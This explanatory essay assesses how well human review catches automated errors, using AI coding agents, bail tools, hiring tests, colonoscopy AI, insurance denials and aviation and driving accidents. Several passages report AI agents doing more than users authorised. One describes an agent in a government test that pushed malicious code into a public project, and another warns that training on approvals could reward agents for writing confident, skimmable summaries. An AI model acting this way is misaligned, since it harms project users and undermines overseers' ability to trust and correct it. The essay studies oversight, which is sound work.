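Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

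The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users were watching for danger, because someone who approves every step can refuse one and has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 32%, the user was supplying technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, found that they did little monitoring while agents worked and put more effort into setting the agent up beforehand and reviewing its output afterwards.

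In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often prompts prevented damage.

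### What a high approval rate can show

A user can approve 97% of commands and still review them very well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless commands she doesn't want, approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 commands at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, fewer than one of the ten dangerous commands.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users evidently read some of what the agent shows them, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which does not show that they would notice a dangerous command.

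To test whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but they did not know what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

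Requiring human approval in addition to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that the testers approved.

The testers may have been less careful than people doing their own work, because they had no code of their own at risk. In the bank login study, people who were only playing a role took more chances. Anthropic gives no false override rate for the testers either, although rejecting a harmless command usually does little harm because the agent can try another way. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes.

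The evidence from real use is less clear-cut. Anthropic searched sessions that its safety systems had flagged for seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In Anthropic's March tests, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Some of those 52 were on record because an employee had refused them.

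Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Whether they would do so carefully has to be measured. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers, rather than by whether there is an approval button. It also notes that a prompt shown after an agent has done something irreversible only notifies the user.

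### How agent design can wear down oversight

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents for much of this behaviour. They draw on existing research and ran no experiment of their own. They argue that users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. To supervise it properly, users must keep track of its plan, earlier actions and tools while it produces text faster than they can read it. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they understand it less well, and the next approval becomes harder to judge.

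Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training may unintentionally produce agents that write more such summaries. Users would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure it in any product.

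Some of their remedies are for companies that build agents. These companies can reserve prompts for decisions that need human judgement, let software check the rest, and show related changes together once a piece of work is complete. Before a consequential step, the agent could ask the user to record her own view or name the assumption her approval depends on.

Employers can also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly practise the work without AI. They should choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the output, and stop rewarding them for volume. They can monitor the review by planting errors, or by checking whether people spend less time on each decision while approving just as much.

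The evidence for these measures is uneven. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which is a reason to try breaks, but Anthropic did not test whether a break would raise it again. Recording a judgement first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

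Developers have made the most visible progress in reducing the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) cut prompts by 84%. The sandbox must be configured correctly for this to work, and people still need to review the agent's work. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that agents had stayed inside the permitted workspace but done more than asked.

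Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during the task. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support, because experienced users did change how they supervised the agent, but the data do not show whether these users caught more of its mistakes.

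### A harmful code change that people stopped

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records that in July 2026 an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project, and a human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused to approve it. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet.

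At least one person besides the maintainer looked at the code. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries a Reuters investigation, identifies Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He found the change while looking for projects to work on and posted a warning that it contained hidden malware. AISI adds that a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

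This is good evidence that human review can add protection, but the conditions were better than those of a user facing her fiftieth prompt of the day. The maintainer was considering a specific change to a project he was responsible for, and the code was public, so a stranger with time to spare could examine it too. It also helped that, as with the phishing reports, one suspicious person could alert everyone else.

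AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance and not on a reliable technical barrier. It is now restricting agents' internet access more tightly and adding monitoring that can block their actions as they happen. AISI learned of the incident through automated security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. One success is not enough to estimate how often maintainers catch harmful changes, especially since the ones they approve may go unnoticed for a long time.

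## Records of human review in hospitals, courts and agencies

Records of real decisions cover months or years of work by people whose choices have consequences, which few experiments can match. But a record of how a decision turned out almost never shows how the alternative would have turned out.

### The outcome of the other choice

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In many places, software estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule it. If she releases someone the software would have detained, the court eventually learns whether that person missed court or was arrested again, but it never learns what someone she detained against the software's recommendation would have done if released.

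Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 get into trouble. The software would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released, and 12 of those 70 got into trouble. The judge jailed the other ten, so the court's records don't show how they would have behaved if released. The software's failure rate could be anywhere from 15% (12 in 80), if all ten would have behaved well, to 27.5% (22 in 80), if all ten would have got into trouble, compared with the judge's 20%.

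A reviewer may also have goals that the software doesn't account for. A manager might hire an applicant who scored lower on a test but can work weekends. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that accuracy may not be a judicial system's only or most important goal. An override that looks like a mistake by the software's measure may therefore be reasonable by another. Bail is easier to study than sentencing in this respect, because the law in some places requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

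### Judges who overrule bail scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied one such place, a large mid-Atlantic city, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. From 2016 to early 2020, its judges used a tool that gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person. Judges also saw information the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted.

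Strict judges release only the defendants they consider safest, so their released defendants may behave well even if the judges are poor at telling people apart. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had chosen the same number to release

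A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the tool scores zero, even if she is stricter or more lenient. A judge with a positive score is worse than the tool at picking whom to release.

The researchers had to estimate the second rate in the formula because it depends on the unseen outcomes. Defendants came before judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Among people below a given risk score, one judge might release 80% and another 95%. The researchers measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended the trend to a judge who would release everyone in the group. Without this step, the records would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool.

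On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

These figures depend on extending a trend beyond most of the data, although several ways of doing so gave similar results. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the judges were probably not just prioritizing one kind of misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, as *Man and machine* (2026) points out, so the successful 10% would be about six people.

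The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to come from how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey about when they impose money bail, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

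The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct.

A court that banned overrides would reduce misconduct on average but lose the benefit of its best judges' overrides. Angelova and colleagues would rather teach judges to do what the best ones do, and constrain the weakest where teaching fails. A court would then need to identify its best and weakest judges, and counting overrides would not help because both groups overrule the tool at similar rates.

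### Pressures on judges and effects on defendants

Judges can respond to other pressures even when the law tells them to consider only risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, found that just before a vote, bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often seems to have benefited the judges more than public safety.

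A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

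Judges do not extend leniency equally to Black and white defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in Kentucky, where judges ignored a risk tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Kentucky had introduced the tool to reform bail, but racial disparities in release grew and the total number of releases did not increase. In Virginia, judges using a risk score sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

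*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule recommendations to release, which raises the number of people in jail. The measure that Angelova and colleagues used would not capture this harm because it takes each judge's release rate as given, so a judge who detained twice as many people as necessary could still score zero.

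Records from child welfare are more favourable to human review. Some research suggests that caseworkers' overrides improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), written with the cooperation of the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, examines people's decisions when the algorithm's scores were wrong. A reviewer can contribute most in such cases, provided that she has other information about the family.

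### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Employers have the same problem of unseen outcomes, since they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an early abstract, the test reached 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had the test with those that did not yet have it.

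Managers were free to overrule the test's hiring recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to overrule it more often made worse hires on average, judged mainly by how long the workers stayed. If managers had been overruling the test because they noticed something useful in interviews, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

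This method avoids guessing how rejected applicants would have performed, because it compares only the people whom different managers hired. It is less direct than the bail study, though. Managers were not assigned to applicants at random, so a manager at an unpopular location might both overrule the test more often and lose workers sooner. A manager who appeared to overrule the test by hiring someone with a low score may first have offered the job to a higher-scoring applicant who turned it down. Employers may also care about more than how long people stay. By this measure, a manager who knowingly picked a fast worker likely to leave within a year would look like a poor judge of applicants.

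Even with these doubts, the finding is evidence against assuming that a manager's final say must improve on a test. It is weaker evidence for forbidding exceptions altogether, since an average across managers can hide a few who make good exceptions, as the bail study found among judges.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A skilled reviewer may become worse at her job after a machine is introduced. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

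*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
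|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it had stayed the same, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

The study took place within a randomised trial, but its main result, the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, comes from a non-random comparison between two periods. Other things also changed between those periods. The last two rows of the table can be fairly compared with each other because, once the centres had the software, the date of an examination determined whether it was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

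The biggest known change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of their searching. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The drop in detection persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the two groups.

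Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines, as would be expected if those rates came from an unusually good three months. A comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations, since the screening programme's suspension would have affected those centres too.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated and focused when they have to work without it. Practising without AI might restore a lost skill, whereas doctors who have stopped concentrating might need only a reminder that the software is off. The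 doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

The last row of the table shows that, in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in about 3 percentage points more patients with AI than without it. But even with AI, they did no better than before it was introduced, and may have done slightly worse. Many randomised trials have compared AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors who were also using AI at other times. If using AI made those doctors worse at unaided examinations, the benefit measured in those trials was too high.

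Later evidence conflicts with the Polish result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls it "a reassuring signal". Doctors could plausibly learn from software that keeps pointing out growths they would have missed, and also pay less attention when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without the software, in a random order. Until such trials settle the question, a hospital that counts on doctors to take over when its software fails should keep measuring how well they do without it.

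### Cigna's bulk denials

The judges and managers made real decisions, even if many of those decisions were poor, but doctors at the American health insurer Cigna seem to have decided almost nothing. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on them in March 2023. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PxDx, of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, software marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

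According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 every working day. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

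One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

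Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and never prevented care, since patients had already received it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, the company says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using it for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

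Cigna could be right that most of the denials followed its policies. The executive who developed the system told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. An average of 1.2 seconds per case, if accurate, is strong evidence that the doctors were not examining cases, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If many were, the doctors' signatures made unexamined mistakes look like medical judgements.

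Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate because few patients make them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. The same problem affects the widely quoted "90% error rate" from a similar lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, according to the complaint. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so successful appeals show that about 0.18% of the denials were wrong, and the true share could be anywhere between that and nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for denials that were not appealed.

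In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the lawsuit against Cigna to continue. Under the patients' health plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But the judge dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. A ruling at this stage does not decide whether the patients' allegations are true, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains.

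No court has yet decided that question. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In August, both sides had proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

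### Comparison with the experiments

The bail and hiring records fit the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that people tend to make the results worse when the machine is better at the task. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which participants predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still much less accurately than the algorithm alone. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse choices than their tool even though they knew more than it did, so a real judge's greater knowledge of the case is not enough reason to dismiss such experiments.

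Judges may also rely on fewer facts than they think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that simple decision trees using only a few facts could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. If judges do decide this way, some who overrule an algorithm are replacing one simple rule with another that nobody has tested.

Experiments only partly explain nominal review. They trace careless approval to habituation, fatigue or too much trust in the machine, which suggests remedies such as breaks and better warnings. Those remedies would have done little at Cigna or at UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, where even a fully alert reviewer would have had trouble changing many outcomes. By the former employees' account, Cigna's doctors had no patient records in front of them, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they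 had handled. At naviHealth, according to the newsletter, staff risked discipline if patients' stays in rehabilitation differed from the software's predictions by more than 1%.

Real reviewers also get distorted feedback. Berger and colleagues found signs that people work better with AI when they learn the correct answer after each case. A bail judge learns when a released defendant commits a crime, but never learns whether a jailed one would have behaved well, so experience may teach her to detain too many people. An insurance doctor hears only about the few denials that patients appeal. Courts cannot easily correct this, because they would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous. An insurer could correct it more easily by sending a random sample of its denials to independent doctors with the full medical records. Van Terheyden's blood test got such a review only because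 he kept appealing.

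## Accidents, rescues and driverless vehicles

An accident investigation covers a single event instead of thousands of decisions, but investigators can often reconstruct it to within a fraction of a second and work out which actions would have prevented it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using the car's data and footage from a camera that faced the operator.

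| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
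| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Steered left |

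The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict where she was going. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had limited emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than a set limit, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

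The design therefore relied most on the operator in the worst emergencies, but it gave her no audible warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. In the experiment that Fitts cited, pilots took 1.55 seconds just to begin moving the controls.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought that the two systems' radars might interfere, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

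The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier.

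Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video it had of them. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, which has made her case a common example of a moral crumple zone.

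The same car with nobody in it would also have hit Herzberg, so the crash is not an argument for removing the operator. Uber's mistake was to use an operator as a substitute for emergency braking. After the crash, it put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's braking switched on and let its own system brake hard to reduce the force of a crash.

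### The collision over Überlingen

The Tempe operator failed to intervene, but on the night of 1 July 2002 an air traffic controller gave an instruction that conflicted with an automated command to an aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision is close, commands them to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

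The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) gives the sequence in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

- 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
- At 43 seconds, the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- At 36 seconds, TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the pilot in charge replied, "He is guiding us down."
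- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction. He then told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, although it was on their left.
- At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS command.
- At 8 seconds, TCAS issued a stronger command to climb in the Tupolev, which kept descending.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

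The controller's instruction might have worked if everyone had followed it and ignored TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. More careful judgement by either crew would not necessarily have helped, because neither knew which instruction the other was following.

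The controller was also working in poor conditions. The BFU found that his employer had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested, and that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure after a TCAS command was for the crew to obey it immediately and then tell the controller, because discussing it first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. FlightGlobal quotes the bureau as acknowledging that this could mean departing from a controller's instructions. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow the TCAS command even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

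EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, was already preparing similar advice when the aircraft collided. Its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) told all crews to follow TCAS commands and described an earlier event in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the command.

The rule leaves the pilots in the loop, because they still fly the manoeuvre, but takes one decision away from the controller for less than a minute. That makes sense because the two TCAS units can immediately coordinate commands in opposite directions, while the controller may not know that either crew has received one.

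### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Aircraft makers also rely on people when they calculate how safe a design is. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

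Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. As the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately to counter it. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which determined the safety requirements the system had to meet.

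Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the aircraft's stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the fault's other effects, which on the real flights included a shaking control column and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The crews on those flights had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

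American guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, Boeing had this result as early as 2012 and never told the regulator or its customers, though no rule required it to. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the four-second assumption was one reason for the "major" classification. Boeing has since accepted that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

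The right response may not work if it comes late. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and the flight data suggest that they used them to cut off the stabiliser's power. But the nose was still trimmed downwards, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

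Removing the pilots from the Boeing 737 MAX would have made it more dangerous, because nobody else could have countered MCAS. The harm came from a decision Boeing made years earlier, not from pilots interfering with good software. Boeing counted on pilots to respond quickly and used that to justify a less demanding standard for the software. A mandate for human oversight can tempt manufacturers to do the same.

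### Petrov and Qantas Flight 72

People have also stopped automated systems from causing disasters. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. He had to evaluate the warning for his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide how to respond, and he told them it was a false alarm.

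Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack. He was right, though he later said he had been only about 50% sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

Checking the satellite warning was a good task for a human reviewer. Petrov knew how a nuclear war was likely to begin, which the satellite system did not take into account, and he had a few minutes to think. Nuclear attacks are also so rare that nearly all warnings of one will be false, so the machine's error rate on warnings was far above any plausible break-even point. But nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched missiles if he had reported the warning as genuine. Another officer might have done so, and the case is therefore weak evidence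 that early-warning officers are generally a reliable safeguard.

Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three units for measuring airspeed and other flight data began producing false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the Airbus A330's nose down so sharply that almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The crew brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet, but the computers pitched the nose down again less than three minutes after the first dive.

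The pilots decided it could happen a third time and diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *In-flight upset* (2011), called their response "timely and appropriate". At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, but everyone survived.

The pilots made a sensible decision while their instruments gave them false information, which is a strong argument for having people who can take over. It is less clear that the pilots prevented a crash. The first command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, so no pilot could have prevented the injuries it caused, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the fault could have had a worse outcome. This was the only known case of the fault in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the software to prevent it from happening again.

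### Why accident reports cannot give a success rate

Investigators write long reports about crashes, but a successful intervention may leave almost no record. The day before the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several of the alerts but not the use of the switches. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the next crew therefore lacked information that could have helped them.

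Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm, and the public did not learn what he had done until the 1990s. Many other rescues must be too ordinary for anyone to write down, such as when a driver brakes just in time to prevent a crash that her car's software would have caused.

Accident files can understate how often human intervention succeeds. If people intervene successfully 1,000 times and fail 20 times, but investigators learn of every failure and only one success in 50, they will have 20 of each. People will appear to succeed half the time, when the true rate is 98%. The files can also overstate success, because famous rescues attract more attention than failures that do no damage. Nor can accident reports be used to calculate how often people override a system needlessly, because needless interventions that cause no crash may not be recorded.

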